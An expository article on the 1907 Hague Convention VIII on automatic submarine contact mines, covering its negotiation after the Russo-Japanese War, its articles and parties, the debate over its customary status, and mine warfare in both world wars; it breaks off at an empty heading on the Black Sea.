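# Hague Convention VIII of 1907 on Naval Contact Mines and Its Place in the Debate on Autonomous Weapons

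## Drifting mines in the Russo-Japanese War and the negotiation of 1907

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 is a treaty on automatic contact mines, which are naval mines that explode when a vessel strikes them. Writers on autonomous weapons cite it because it is an early attempt by governments to agree on limits for a weapon with no human operator at the moment of attack. Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute the definition.

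Delegates of 44 states negotiated the treaty at the Second Peace Conference, which met at The Hague from June to October 1907. They conceded in the preamble that it was "impossible to forbid" contact mines and undertook to restrict them instead (*Submarine Contact Mines*, sent to the US Senate by President Roosevelt, 1908). The treaty responded to the war of 1904–05 between Russia and Japan, and in particular to the siege of Port Arthur, the Russian naval base in northern China.

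### How the mines worked and how they came adrift

The jurist Higgins (1909), in *Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, distinguished three kinds of mine. An observation mine is anchored near the coast and wired to the shore, where a person watches for ships and fires it electrically. Higgins regarded it as harmless to peaceful shipping, and the treaty does not regulate it. An anchored contact mine is a buoyant case of explosive attached by a cable to a heavy weight on the seabed. The length of the cable sets how deep the mine floats, and it explodes when struck by any hull, whether a battleship's or a fishing junk's. An unanchored contact mine explodes in the same way but has no cable, so it drifts with the wind and current.

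An anchored mine becomes a drifting mine when its cable breaks. This turned out to be the main problem off Port Arthur, although people did not see it clearly at first. In the spring of 1904 mines sank the Russian battleship *Petropavlovsk* in the outer roadstead and, apparently, the Japanese battleship *Hatsuse* ten miles out at sea. Reports then spread that the Russians were setting mines adrift on purpose. The crew of a press boat claimed to have passed two mines within two miles of the British port of Wei-hai-Wei, nearly a hundred miles from Port Arthur. One correspondent guessed that four hundred were loose in the area, and insurance rates in London reportedly rose. Hershey (1904), in *Some Questions of International Law Arising from the Russo-Japanese War*, collected these reports during the war and judged the charge against Russia plausible but unproven. Either the Russians had released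 mines on the high seas or they had anchored them badly in coastal waters, and some Japanese mines had apparently come loose too.

Hershey also noted that newspapers attributed to the Russians the defence that anything is allowed in war unless a treaty or rule of international law specifically forbids it. He disagreed. He argued that the sea is a common highway, and that where the rights of belligerents (states at war) and neutrals (states taking no part) conflict, the presumption should favour the neutral. Nearly all the jurists and officers whom the press consulted condemned laying mines on the open sea. Among the British and Americans, Hershey found only one dissenter, the British admiral Sir Cyprian Bridge.

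The US Navy gave a fuller account in a memorandum that the State Department attached to a diplomatic letter, *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906). The Navy estimated that the Russians and Japanese had together laid 3,000 to 5,000 mines in and around the harbour entrance and for some miles outside it. The mines were anchored, reportedly on chains. The chains corroded, or the constant movement of the water chafed them through, especially in the severe winter storms of that coast. If a chain broke close to the mine, the mine rose to the surface, where a lookout could see it in smooth weather. If it broke near the bottom, the weight of the hanging chain pulled the mine under, and it drifted unseen below the surface.

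Ships reported about 100 to 150 drifting mines to port captains along the China coast, and the captains warned other vessels of the positions. The Navy thought these were a small fraction of the mines adrift. Most were sighted between Newchwang, in the far north, and the Saddle Islands near Shanghai. Many mines also washed ashore in Japan. In September 1905 a squadron of American warships steamed from Chefoo to Shanghai, passing about five miles off the Shantung Promontory. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course struck a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people.

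The Navy listed 19 ships that drifting mines had destroyed. Six were Japanese and one was Russian. The other twelve belonged to neutrals: five Chinese, four British, two German and one American. At least three of the 19 sank in 1906, after the war had ended.

China reported a much larger toll at The Hague, estimating that mines had killed five to six hundred Chinese civilians. Its delegation said that a great many coasters, fishing boats, junks and sampans had sunk with all hands, and that the government still had to equip coastal vessels with special gear for raising and destroying mines. The estimate came without a list of names, and the delegates remarked that the western world had never learned the details. But small craft lost with everyone aboard would not have reached an American naval officer's list, so the two counts do not contradict each other.

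### The American position in 1906

In August 1906 the French chargé d'affaires in Washington, prompted by the Paris chamber of commerce, suggested that the coming Hague conference take up the problem. Elihu Root, the Secretary of State, replied on 16 October that the United States was inclined to favour an agreement. He considered mines as legitimate as torpedoes, but only under "reasonable control", by which he meant control of the area in which a mine is dangerous and of how long it stays dangerous. He rejected the idea that belligerents could pay for the neutral ships they sank, because nobody could establish whose mine had sunk a given ship.

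Root's letter drew on one from Truman Newberry, the acting Secretary of the Navy, who thought it "highly impolitic" for the United States to join a complete ban. The country had a long coastline, mines defended harbours more cheaply than any equally effective alternative, and the army had lately spent large sums on a system of anchored mines that its gunners could fire at will or set to explode on contact. Newberry did want regulation, and he started from three rules drafted by the Naval War College in 1905. The first prohibited unanchored contact mines unless their construction made them harmless after "a limited time", and certainly before they left the area of immediate fighting. The second prohibited anchored contact mines that stayed live after breaking loose. The third required belligerents using anchored mines to take precautions for the safety of neutrals.

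Newberry accepted the second and third rules but reduced the first to a flat prohibition of unanchored contact mines. He argued that states would never agree on what "a limited time" meant or where "the area of immediate belligerent activities" ended. The only limits he could defend were those of an ordinary torpedo, which ran for a few minutes over a short distance. A navy might as well fire a torpedo as use a mine that had to become harmless just as quickly, unless the mine was cheaper to build. Root's letter kept the comparison with torpedoes but would have left unanchored mines lawful within those limits.

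Newberry also considered a weaker fleet that flees into a bay and hastily mines the channel behind it, a case that came up again at The Hague. A rule requiring mines to become harmless once adrift might deprive the fleet of that protection if such mines were too hard to lay in a hurry. Newberry doubted that they would be. Even if they were, he held, the neutral's right came first, and the "belligerent's remedy is to improve his contact mine."

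### The proposals at The Hague

Britain submitted the strictest draft to the conference. It would have banned all unanchored contact mines, and anchored ones that remained dangerous after breaking loose. Belligerents could lay mines only in their own or the enemy's territorial waters, extended to ten miles off major naval ports, and could not use them to blockade commerce. After the war, each side would tell the other where its mines lay. Captain Ottley, the British naval delegate, said he had no objection to mines that people controlled by wire from the shore. He pointed out that the waters off China carried comparatively few ships, and said that the mines used there would have caused one catastrophe after another near Dover, Gibraltar or the entrance to the Baltic.

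Britain would have had to change little to follow these principles. According to Higgins, its navy had stopped using unanchored mines, and its anchored mines already became harmless when they broke from their moorings. The limits on area would have restricted weaker navies more. Captain Castiglia of Italy called mines a cheap defence for states with a small fleet, and proposed to allow unanchored mines that became harmless within an hour of laying. A weak ship pursued by a stronger one might have no other way to protect itself. Japan proposed a similar amendment, which Britain accepted.

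Russia wanted to require only that mines become harmless "as far as possible", and asked for time to replace old stocks. Germany proposed to allow mines throughout the "theatre of war", which it defined to include any stretch of sea where fighting was under way, had just ended, or might break out because the two sides' forces were present or approaching. That definition seems to cover almost any place where a mine would be useful. The Netherlands sought to keep straits between open seas free of mines and to make the state that laid a mine pay for the damage to neutrals.

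On 11 July General Porter presented the American draft. It was almost word for word the War College's three rules with Newberry's correction, so it banned unanchored contact mines without exception. It did not limit where a belligerent could lay anchored mines. If they lay within "the area of immediate belligerent activities", the belligerent only had to take due precautions for neutrals. Newberry had objected that this phrase was too vague for the first rule, but he left it in the third.

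After ten long meetings on the proposals, a drafting committee presented a text on 17 September. It required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after their layer lost control of them, and confined anchored mines to within three miles of the coast, or ten miles off naval ports. A large exception allowed belligerents to lay anchored mines beyond those limits within "the sphere of their immediate activity", provided the mines became harmless within two hours of being left unattended.

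The proposal was unpopular. Admiral Siegel of Germany said that a fleet blockading a coast might lie twenty miles out, beyond the reach of a defender confined to territorial waters, and that the one-hour limit was useless to a small force running from a larger one. Sir Ernest Satow, for Britain, called the exception a licence to strew the high seas with mines and thought the two-hour mechanism impracticable. Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, the chief German delegate, then unexpectedly offered to agree to a complete ban on unanchored mines for five years, to show respect for public opinion.

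### The votes

Higgins took the counts from the official record of the conference. The most important were these:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Absent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban unanchored mines for five years (Germany) | 15 | 9 | 14 | 6 | Inconclusive; the one-hour rule stood |
| Keep anchored mines within territorial waters | 15 | 11 | 10 | 8 | Carried, then dropped |
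| Delete the exception for "immediate activity" (Britain) | 28 | 0 | 4 | 12 | Carried |
| Allow anchored mines only to defend a state's own coast (Colombia) | 16 | 15 | 6 | 7 | Failed |
| Set deadlines of one and three years for replacing old mines (Britain) | 17 | 9 | 10 | 8 | Failed |

Four of the five proposals drew more votes for than against but still failed. After a long argument over whether small majorities counted, the committee ordered a new draft that kept only what had won the support of more than half of the delegations. Abstaining therefore had much the same effect as voting no. The new draft dropped the limits on where belligerents could lay anchored mines, except for a ban on mining an enemy's coast solely to stop commercial shipping. Higgins thought this ban futile because a belligerent needed only to claim some other purpose.

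The Colombian amendment was the last serious attempt to restore a limit. Triana, who proposed it, called mines the most treacherous of modern weapons and the work of an absent enemy. He argued that the law allows killing in self-defence but not killing by such means. Britain and China supported him. Germany and Austria-Hungary answered that nobody could reliably tell a defensive mine from an offensive one. In September 1914, with Britain at war, a member of the House of Commons asked why the amendment had failed when it had more supporters than opponents. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, replied that the majority was not absolute (Hansard, 1914).

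Russia's and Japan's positions on unanchored mines confused people even then. The Spectator (1907) reported that both countries wanted to prohibit the mines entirely. Their delegates did speak for the prohibition in the committee's draft, but that prohibition included the one-hour exception. Japan voted against the five-year ban, and Russia abstained.

### Did the United States defeat the British proposals?

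Britain never asked for a ban on all mines. It proposed a ban on unanchored mines, and the American draft was as strict on these as the British one. The United States voted with Britain and Germany for the five-year prohibition, while Italy, Japan and the Netherlands were among those who voted against. The historian Richard Dunley argues in *Mines* that Britain pushed for a ban on mines and that American opposition, more than German, defeated it, because the United States came to value a cheap and flexible weapon above its humanitarian doubts. The record does not support this claim as it stands. Hull (1908), who followed the conference as a journalist and wrote from its official record, reports in *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* that the American, British and Japanese delegates all argued that the drafting committee's rules were too weak, and the Germans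 that they were too strict.

Porter, however, found many technical faults in the September draft and said his delegation could accept only a few of its articles. The United States, because of the Philippines, joined Japan and Turkey in making reservations to the Dutch proposal on straits. A press cable of 2 September, printed in the Otago Daily Times as *The Peace Convention* (1907), listed Germany, Russia, France "and possibly the United States" among the powers refusing precautions that Britain and Japan thought essential. Most important, the American draft set no territorial limit on the laying of anchored mines. Once the one-hour rule had settled the question of unanchored mines, such a limit was the part of the British plan that mattered most.

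Dunley's claim might hold in a narrower form, that the United States helped to defeat the limits on where mines could be laid. Higgins names the states on each side only for the five-year ban and does not show how the United States voted on the territorial limit or the Colombian amendment. Neither proposal would have passed with one more vote. American influence on smaller delegations could have mattered more than a single vote, but Dunley's article, a short piece based on his book about Britain and the mine, contains no document or tally showing that it did.

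### Satow and Marschall

The full conference adopted the treaty on 9 October 1907, and Satow immediately criticized it. He said Britain had voted for it only as a step toward something better. He argued that neutrals' right to safe navigation should come before belligerents' right to fight on the high seas, which belligerents used only temporarily. Yet the treaty let belligerents lay anchored mines anywhere, whether in their own waters, the enemy's or the open sea, and Satow warned of the consequences if one sank a large neutral liner.

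Marschall replied that a belligerent who lays mines takes on a heavy responsibility and would do so only from urgent military need. He said that "conscience, good sense and the sentiment of duty" would guide sailors more surely than law, and that German officers would always observe the unwritten law of humanity. His better argument was that if states adopt rules a navy cannot keep in an emergency, the navy will break them, and respect for the rest of the law will suffer. He preferred to wait seven years, when the treaty's first term would end, and try again.

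Higgins was unimpressed by the appeal to conscience, since no state relies on its citizens' consciences to prevent murder and theft. He did not really answer the point about rules that could not be kept. Satow had already tried to limit the damage by declaring that the treaty's silence about an act did not make the act lawful. Newspapers had attributed the opposite argument to the Russians as their defence in 1904. Britain attached Satow's declaration to its signature as a formal reservation.

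## What the treaty requires and whom it binds

The convention has thirteen articles. Articles 1 to 5 set the rules for mines and torpedoes, Article 6 gives states time to replace old mines, and Article 7 limits the wars in which the convention applies. The remaining articles mostly cover ratification and duration.

### Article 1 and the meaning of "control"

Article 1 prohibits three kinds of weapon unless they become harmless under set conditions. In the US State Department's printed English translation, unanchored contact mines must be "so constructed as to become harmless" within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored contact mines must become harmless "as soon as they have broken loose from their moorings", and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss. All three rules require self-neutralisation, a built-in mechanism that makes a weapon harmless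 after a set time or event. A drifting mine needs a timer, while an anchored mine needs something that reacts when the cable breaks, such as a switch that stays armed only while the cable pulls on it.

The hour runs from the loss of control, not from the moment of laying. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), the summary of a workshop of legal experts, at one point describes drifting mines as becoming harmless within an hour "of being laid", though it quotes the article correctly a few pages later. The difference could be large, because no article defines control. A crew that keeps its ship near a drifting mine can warn other vessels away or sink the mine with gunfire, but cannot steer it. If keeping watch in this way counts as control, the hour does not begin until the ship stops doing so, whereas if control requires a line or a wire, the hour begins as the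 mine leaves the deck.

A 2-knot current carries a mine 2 nautical miles in an hour. The table compares this with the drift under the limit Newberry favoured in 1906, the duration of a torpedo's run, taken here as five minutes for illustration.

| How long the mine stays live | Time adrift | Distance on a 2-knot current |
|---|---|---|
| For a torpedo's run | 5 minutes | about 300 metres |
| Under Article 1, if control ends at laying | 1 hour | 2 nautical miles |
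| Under Article 1, if the layer keeps control for three hours and then leaves | 4 hours | 8 nautical miles |
| Indefinitely, because the mechanism fails | 1 day | 48 nautical miles |

At that last rate, a mine from Port Arthur would reach Wei-hai-Wei, nearly a hundred miles away, in about two days. The one-hour limit was a compromise between the needs of a fleeing warship and the safety of other shipping, according to the Chatham House summary. Two miles of drift may matter much more in a crowded strait than in an empty sea.

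The treaty also leaves unclear whether a navy is in breach if a mechanism fails. The rule on unanchored mines covers how they are "constructed", so a well-designed mine that stays live by accident seems to comply. The rule on anchored mines lacks that word and forbids laying mines "which do not become harmless" on breaking loose. Read literally, it would put the layer in breach after one failure. Article 6 supports the more lenient reading of both rules, since it treats compliance as a matter of owning "perfected mines of the pattern contemplated". But no article sets an acceptable failure rate, a test, or a period for which the mechanism must survive in seawater, even though chains, which are much simpler, had corroded badly off Port Arthur over a winter.

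### Articles 2 to 6

Article 2 forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". Modern American doctrine supports Higgins's low opinion of this ban. *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict* (Pedrozo, 2024) cites the US Navy's handbook and the Defense Department's manual for the view that mining an enemy port for another purpose, such as a strategic blockade, is lawful even if it incidentally affects commercial shipping. Article 2 also covers only the enemy's coast and ports, so it does not forbid laying a minefield across a trade route in the open sea, whatever the purpose.

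Article 3 applies only to anchored mines. It requires belligerents to take "every possible precaution" for the security of peaceful shipping, but the specific duties that follow are weaker. Belligerents must "do their utmost" to make the mines harmless "within a limited time", much the same phrase that Newberry had rejected in 1906. They must announce the danger zones to ship owners and governments only if the mines "cease to be under surveillance", and then only "as soon as military exigencies permit". A navy therefore owes no announcement under this clause while it keeps a patrol boat beside its minefield, and if it withdraws the boat, it decides for itself when it can give up secrecy. The Chatham House experts accepted that, as a result, a failure to notify immediately is not automatically a violation.

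The treaty therefore restricts drifting mines more tightly than anchored ones. A drifting mine must become harmless within an hour after control over it ends, while an anchored mine that stays moored may lawfully remain dangerous for years, provided the state that laid it can claim to have done its utmost to make it harmless.

Article 4 extends the same rules to neutrals that mine their own coasts, but with a stricter duty to warn. A neutral must tell ship owners in advance where the mines are, with no exception for military need.

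Under Article 5 the parties undertake "to do their utmost to remove" their own mines when the war ends. If one belligerent laid anchored mines off the other's coast, it must report their positions, and the coastal state must clear them. This presupposes that the state that laid the mines kept records, though no article requires it to. States can agree to divide the work differently. Pedrozo notes that the agreement that ended the American war in Vietnam required the United States to clear the mines from North Vietnamese waters itself.

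Article 6 covers states that did not yet own mines meeting the new requirements and so "could not at present carry out" Articles 1 and 3. These states undertake to convert their stock "as soon as possible". The article sets no date because the deadlines Britain proposed had failed. The natural reading is that these states could keep laying old mines in the meantime, and each was left to judge how soon it could convert them.

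None of the thirteen articles provides for inspection, names anyone to decide whether a mine complied, or sets a penalty or compensation for a breach. A breach would also have been hard to prove, because a mine is difficult to trace to its owner, as Root noted, and the explosion destroys the mechanism an inspector would want to examine.

The convention does not restrict where belligerents may lay anchored mines, so it permits them on the high seas. Other law has since narrowed this freedom. The Chatham House experts held that a belligerent mining international waters must have "due regard" for neutral states' interests, which may mean leaving them a safe route. The law of neutrality also bars belligerents from mining neutral territorial waters. The convention does not cover observation mines, because they are not automatic.

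### Which wars and which states

Under Article 7, the rules apply only "between Contracting Powers, and then only if all the belligerents are parties", a condition international lawyers call a general participation clause. The rules bind two parties to the convention that fight each other. If a third state that never ratified joins the war, whatever the size of its fleet, the rules no longer bind any belligerent, including the original two in their dealings with each other. Landlocked Bolivia, for example, signed the convention but did not ratify it, so by entering a naval war it could in principle have released every other belligerent.

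The Dutch government keeps the register of parties and publishes it in its treaty database, the Verdragenbank, under the title *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*. The first ratifications came on 27 November 1909, and the convention entered into force on 26 January 1910. By August 1914 it bound 22 states, including Britain, Germany, France, Austria-Hungary, Japan and the United States. Italy, the Ottoman Empire, Greece and Bulgaria had signed but not ratified it. Russia had not signed. It entered the First World War on 1 August 1914, four days after the war began, and under Article 7 its participation was enough to keep the convention from applying as treaty law.

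Russia's later position is unclear. Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, recounts that the Dutch government asked the Soviet Union in 1955 whether it considered itself bound by the Hague conventions that Russia had ratified. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that it recognised the conventions of 1899 and 1907, and attached a list that included the one on contact mines, which Russia had never ratified. Ukraine confirmed in 2015 that it had inherited whatever the Soviet note covered. Plotnikov doubts that a diplomatic note can substitute for ratification, and concludes that neither Russia nor Ukraine is a party.

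Several states made reservations to particular articles. According to the Verdragenbank register, Germany and France ratified with reservations to Article 2, so two of the largest naval powers never accepted even the weak rule on commercial shipping. Siam and the Dominican Republic made reservations to the one-hour rule, though the Dominican Republic did not ratify. The Ottoman delegation declared that it could not commit itself to improvements "not yet universally known", to any limit on defending the Dardanelles and the Bosphorus, or to the conversion of old mines. These reservations had no practical effect because the empire never ratified.

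The delegates expected to agree on fuller rules later, and the preamble describes these as lasting "until such time as it is found possible" to do so. Article 11 set a first term of seven years, which ended in January 1917, and Article 12 obliged the parties to reopen the question six months before that unless a third peace conference had already settled it. The third conference never met, so the duty fell due in July 1916, during the First World War, when the main parties were laying mines against each other. After that term, the convention continued under Article 11 for every state that did not withdraw, and the register shows no withdrawals.

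No later treaty has replaced Hague Convention VIII. Sweden proposed a protocol on naval mines under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that has since become the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Other states gave the proposal little support, according to *Naval mines* (2017), an article by David Letts, a former legal officer in the Australian navy.

### Customary status

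Because Article 7 excludes so many wars, the convention's legal force today depends largely on customary international law. Customary rules bind states because states follow them believing they are law, whether or not they signed a treaty. Most specialists think the rules on contact mines have become customary law. The Chatham House experts took this view, and Pedrozo relies on custom when he applies the rules to Russia. Letts, in *Naval mines*, cites a Soviet view that the convention counts as custom "for all its weak points".

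Plotnikov is more sceptical, and complains that supporters of customary status tend to assume it. He objects that Article 7 itself restricts the rules to states that chose to be bound. He also thinks too few states joined. He counts 28 ratifications, while the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines has more than 150 parties and lawyers still do not regard it as custom. He argues that the small number of states in 1907 does not explain this, because others could have joined later, as Finland, Ethiopia and, in 1978, South Africa did. The International Court of Justice has said that wide participation in a treaty may be enough to create custom if the participants include the states whose interests the rules specially affect. Plotnikov thinks the convention fails this test too, since the signatories include landlocked states while Russia, Spain and Portugal stayed out.

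The objection from Article 7 is weaker than it looks because a participation clause limits the rules only as treaty obligations. States can still come to treat the same rules as law on other grounds, and if they do, the clause no longer matters, as Adam Roberts and Richard Guelff observe in a passage that *Naval mines* quotes. The Nuremberg tribunal considered a similar clause in the 1907 convention on land warfare and held that the convention's rules had become customary law by 1939, so it did not need to decide whether the clause excluded them.

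The argument about membership is stronger, though some of its details are wrong. Plotnikov lists India among the coastal states that did not join, while the Verdragenbank register records it as a party by succession. Landlocked signatories also prove little either way. Participation by the main naval powers is what matters, and Britain, the United States, France, Germany and Japan all took part. Russia remains a serious exception. But ratification is only one kind of evidence, and a finding of custom also requires evidence that states follow the rules out of a sense of legal duty, which counting parties or surveying manuals cannot provide.

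Plotnikov argues that the convention gives specific form to two principles that are certainly customary law, though he does not accept that the convention itself is. Distinction requires belligerents to direct attacks only at military objectives, and precaution requires them to take care to spare civilians.

The International Court of Justice has come closest to that position. In October 1946 mines damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel, within Albanian waters, and Britain sued. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible because it had failed to warn of the minefield. The Court based the duty to warn on general principles rather than the 1907 convention, which it described as "applicable in time of war". It cited three principles: elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to let its territory be used to violate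 the rights of other states. The reasoning suited Britain, which had repeated Satow's declaration about the treaty's silence when it ratified the convention in 1909.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) the Court considered mines that the United States had laid in and near Nicaraguan ports. It found that the United States had broken customary law by not disclosing their existence and location, and called this a breach of the humanitarian principles underlying the 1907 convention. Plotnikov reads the judgment more narrowly, as only mentioning the convention's duty to notify. On either reading, both cases concern warnings, and the Court has never ruled that the one-hour limit, or the requirement that a mine become harmless when its cable breaks, binds states that are not parties.

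### Influence mines

An influence mine detonates in response to a passing ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure, without contact. The convention mentions only automatic contact mines, and almost everyone agrees that, read strictly, it does not cover the newer influence mines. Experts disagree about what customary law adds. Steven Haines, whom Plotnikov quotes, accepts that the convention's rules have customary status "in relation to automatic contact mines alone". He acknowledges that those rules, combined with other customary law, led experts to draft broader rules covering all sea mines, but he thinks extending the convention itself would require a new treaty.

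Letts (2014), in *Beyond Hague VIII*, starts from the same strict reading but puts more weight on general principles. He takes four from the San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare that an international group of experts drafted between 1988 and 1994:

- Belligerents may use mines only for a legitimate military purpose.
- They must keep some control over their mines, or be able to make them safe if control is lost.
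- They must give notice of minefields.
- They must record where the minefields are, so that someone can clear them after the war.

In his later article, Letts went further and described the principles derived from the convention as customary law for every type of mine. These principles cover more weapons than Article 1 does but are less precise. An engineer can design a mine to meet Article 1's one-hour limit, and an inspector could test it, but "some control" is too vague a standard to design for or test.

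National manuals also tend to support applying the convention's rules to influence mines. Plotnikov reports that the San Remo Manual largely repeats the convention's provisions but drops the words "automatic" and "contact", and that the British, New Zealand and Norwegian manuals follow it. The American manual cites the convention often and does not separate contact mines from influence mines. The French manual keeps the old wording and does not explain whether the limits extend further. Plotnikov found no state that denies that the rules cover influence mines. This suggests that states accept the broader reading, but several governments avoid the question in their manuals, which does not show that they accept it.

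The newest restatement, *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023), does not settle the matter either. According to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, some of the experts revising the San Remo Manual left that project, unhappy with its slow pace and with the limits on changing the San Remo rules. They wrote the Newport Manual, which is meant to state only current law. The Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) reports no major doctrinal changes in the second edition. The manual describes both contact and influence mines, but Plotnikov finds that it restates the 1907 provisions without saying whether they cover influence mines. Pedrozo, who like Letts helped write the manual, writes in his own name that the convention applies strictly to contact mines and serves as "a general guide" for other mines.

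The choice between these views matters when an influence mine breaks loose. Under the principle Letts takes from San Remo, its owner must be able to make it safe. According to the Chatham House summary, a mine that can discriminate need not become inactive when it drifts away, because it should attack only legitimate targets. That exemption depends on the mine's sensors telling ships apart as well in unfamiliar water as where its owner laid it. It also assumes that the mine can recognise a neutral warship, which may resemble an enemy's in size, sound and magnetic field.

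General principles may not fill the gap as well as their supporters hope. The most detailed modern treaty rules on protecting civilians, in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, mostly do not apply to fighting between ships at sea, so lawyers must also rely on custom here. The customary principle of proportionality forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Letts doubts that it can do much to restrain mining. A state that lays a minefield cannot know who will be aboard the ship that strikes a mine weeks later, and he finds no clear answer to whether the state must keep reassessing the need for the minefield after laying it.

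## How the rules fared in war

Because of the participation clause in Article 7, the convention has not strictly applied as a treaty in any war since 1907. Navies can follow rules that do not formally bind them, so this alone does not mean that the rules failed. Whether anyone stopped or punished those who ignored the rules is a separate question.

### The First World War

Germany began laying mines within hours of Britain's entry into the war. On 5 August 1914 the *Königin Luise*, a converted passenger steamer, laid anchored contact mines in the open sea off Suffolk. British warships sank it the same day, and the next morning one of its mines sank the cruiser *Amphion*. In late August German ships mined the approaches to the Tyne and the Humber, and in October the liner *Berlin* laid the minefield north of Ireland that sank the battleship *Audacious*. Neutral vessels, including Danish steamers,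 were hitting mines in the North Sea before the end of August.

Even if the treaty had applied, Germany would have broken few of its rules, since it allowed belligerents to anchor mines on the high seas and Germany had made a reservation to Article 2. Germany's conduct was hardest to defend under Article 3, because Germany did not tell neutral ships where the mines were. It could have argued that belligerents had to announce danger zones only once military needs allowed, but it would have struggled to show that it took "every possible precaution", as the article also required.

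On 11 August 1914 the British government complained to neutrals that Germany was scattering mines indiscriminately, and reserved the right to do the same. The US State Department answered that a German violation gave Britain no reason to add to the danger for neutral ships. On 2 October the Admiralty announced a British minefield between the Thames estuary and the Belgian coast, and on 2 November it declared the whole North Sea a military area. Neutral ships that left the routes it prescribed did so at their own risk.

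Britain was laying mines in the open sea within two months of going to war, despite the stricter view of the law that Satow had stated in 1907. It justified this as retaliation, an excuse it needed under Satow's view but not under the convention. By 1918 it had laid roughly 128,000 mines, about three times as many as Germany.

The largest field was the North Sea barrage of 1918, a belt of about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway. The US Navy laid some 56,000 of them. Neutral Norway closed the gap along its own coast with mines that autumn. By then it had lost about half its merchant tonnage, mostly to submarines.

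The American mines in the barrage had a water-pressure safety switch that closed the firing circuit only at depth, so a mine that broke loose and floated to the surface should have become harmless, as Article 1 requires. It is harder to establish how reliably this worked. Several thousand mines, most of them British, washed ashore in the neutral Netherlands during the war, so mooring cables clearly failed often. The number of strandings does not show how often the safety mechanisms failed, however, because a stranded mine may be live or dead.

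### Benson's proposals of 1919

In *Naval Mines*, a memorandum of 28 January 1919, Admiral William Benson, the US Navy's senior officer, reviewed the treaty for the American delegation at the Paris peace conference. He called its provisions "for the most part ineffective" because of their qualifying phrases, and blamed the opposition of various states, "notably Germany". The treaty did not appear to him to have hampered seven powers that had ratified it, including the United States, from mining the high seas on an unprecedented scale. He concluded that the use of mines there was "entirely open and unregulated", and drafted stricter rules.

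| Subject | Convention of 1907 | Benson's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mines | Lawful if harmless within an hour after control ends | Lawful only against an enemy vessel in sight, with the same one-hour limit |
| Where belligerents may anchor contact mines | No general limit | Only in belligerents' territorial waters |
| Warning of danger zones | Once surveillance ends and military needs permit | Before laying |
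| Clearance after the war | Each state removes its own mines, but a coastal state clears those an enemy anchored off its coast | Each state immediately clears the mines in its own waters |

Benson's draft would have outlawed the barrage that his own navy had finished three months earlier. He acknowledged that such fields had been useful, crediting the deep minefield across the Strait of Dover with about forty submarines in a single year, a figure well above later tallies. The Dover field also forced neutral ships through a narrow passage where Allied warships could supervise them. Benson considered this an "undoubted infringement of neutral rights", though he thought most neutrals had found it in their interest at the time.

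Benson's argument for a territorial limit was partly technical. Storms and tides disturb anchored mines, the depth-setting mechanism is unreliable, and anchors and cables decay, so even a field laid deep enough to catch only submarines eventually endangers surface ships. The 1907 conference had concentrated on drifting mines, but these worried Benson less because a mine dropped during a battle and dead soon afterwards was "no serious threat to neutrals".

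Benson's limit on minelaying also suited American interests. He observed that the American coast had no special need of minefields far offshore, whereas a country whose ports were near an enemy's might need them to delay an attack. He held that this need did not justify closing the high seas. No later treaty adopted his limit, and the 1907 convention was still the only treaty on naval mines when war broke out in 1939.

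### The Second World War

In the autumn of 1939 German ships, submarines and aircraft laid magnetic mines, a type of influence mine, on the seabed in the shallow approaches to British ports. The neutral Dutch liner *Simon Bolivar* sank off Harwich on 18 November, killing more than eighty people, and the Japanese liner *Terukuni Maru*, also neutral, sank three days later.

Britain accused Germany of breaking the convention by mining shipping lanes without warning. In reprisal, an Order in Council of 27 November 1939 authorised the Royal Navy to seize German exports even aboard neutral ships. The order was the closest anyone came to enforcing the 1907 rules in either world war. Neutral traders bore much of the cost, and several of their governments protested. The accusation was open to doubt because the convention, read strictly, does not cover influence mines like those Germany had laid.

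The British countered the mines more successfully by technical means. On 23 November they recovered one intact from the mudflats at Shoeburyness, and then learned to reduce ships' magnetism and to sweep with electric cables. In April 1940 Britain itself mined the territorial waters of neutral Norway. It announced the danger areas and justified the mining by citing Germany's use of those waters.

Aircraft made it possible to lay mines far inside enemy territory. The Royal Air Force laid about 47,000 during the war, and in 1945 American bombers dropped about 12,000 around Japan in a campaign named Operation Starvation. As the name suggests, the campaign's purpose was close to the one Article 2 forbids, but commercial shipping was not the "sole object" because the mines also endangered Japanese warships and troop transports. Most were also influence mines, and Article 2 covers only contact mines.

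No one appears to have been punished for minelaying after either world war. The naval cases at the Leipzig war crimes trials of 1921 concerned submarine attacks, as did the Nuremberg tribunal's findings on how Admirals Dönitz and Raeder conducted the war at sea. Proof would have been difficult, as Root had foreseen. In January 1940 Germany exploited this difficulty by ordering submarine commanders to attack without warning in waters where it could blame mines.

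### Clearing the mines

The duty to clear mines fared better than most of the convention's other rules, though largely because states wrote it into new agreements. The armistice of 1918 obliged Germany to reveal where it had laid mines outside its own waters, and the Treaty of Versailles required it to sweep a large part of the eastern North Sea. The US Navy spent much of 1919 sweeping its share of the northern barrage. After 1945 an international board in London divided European waters among the Allied navies, and about 27,000 men of the defeated German navy swept mines under British command.

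These arrangements followed the aims of Article 5 but not its division of labour, since the victors decided who swept what. The work was never finished. According to Just Security's *Legal and Operational Issues in the Strait of Hormuz*, a multinational operation has been clearing the Baltic since 1997. An estimated 160,000 mines from the two World Wars remained when it began, and it has dealt with about a fifth of them, which would leave some 128,000. Article 5 requires only that states "do their utmost", so it is hard to say whether the failure to finish is a breach.

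### The Black Sea since 2022

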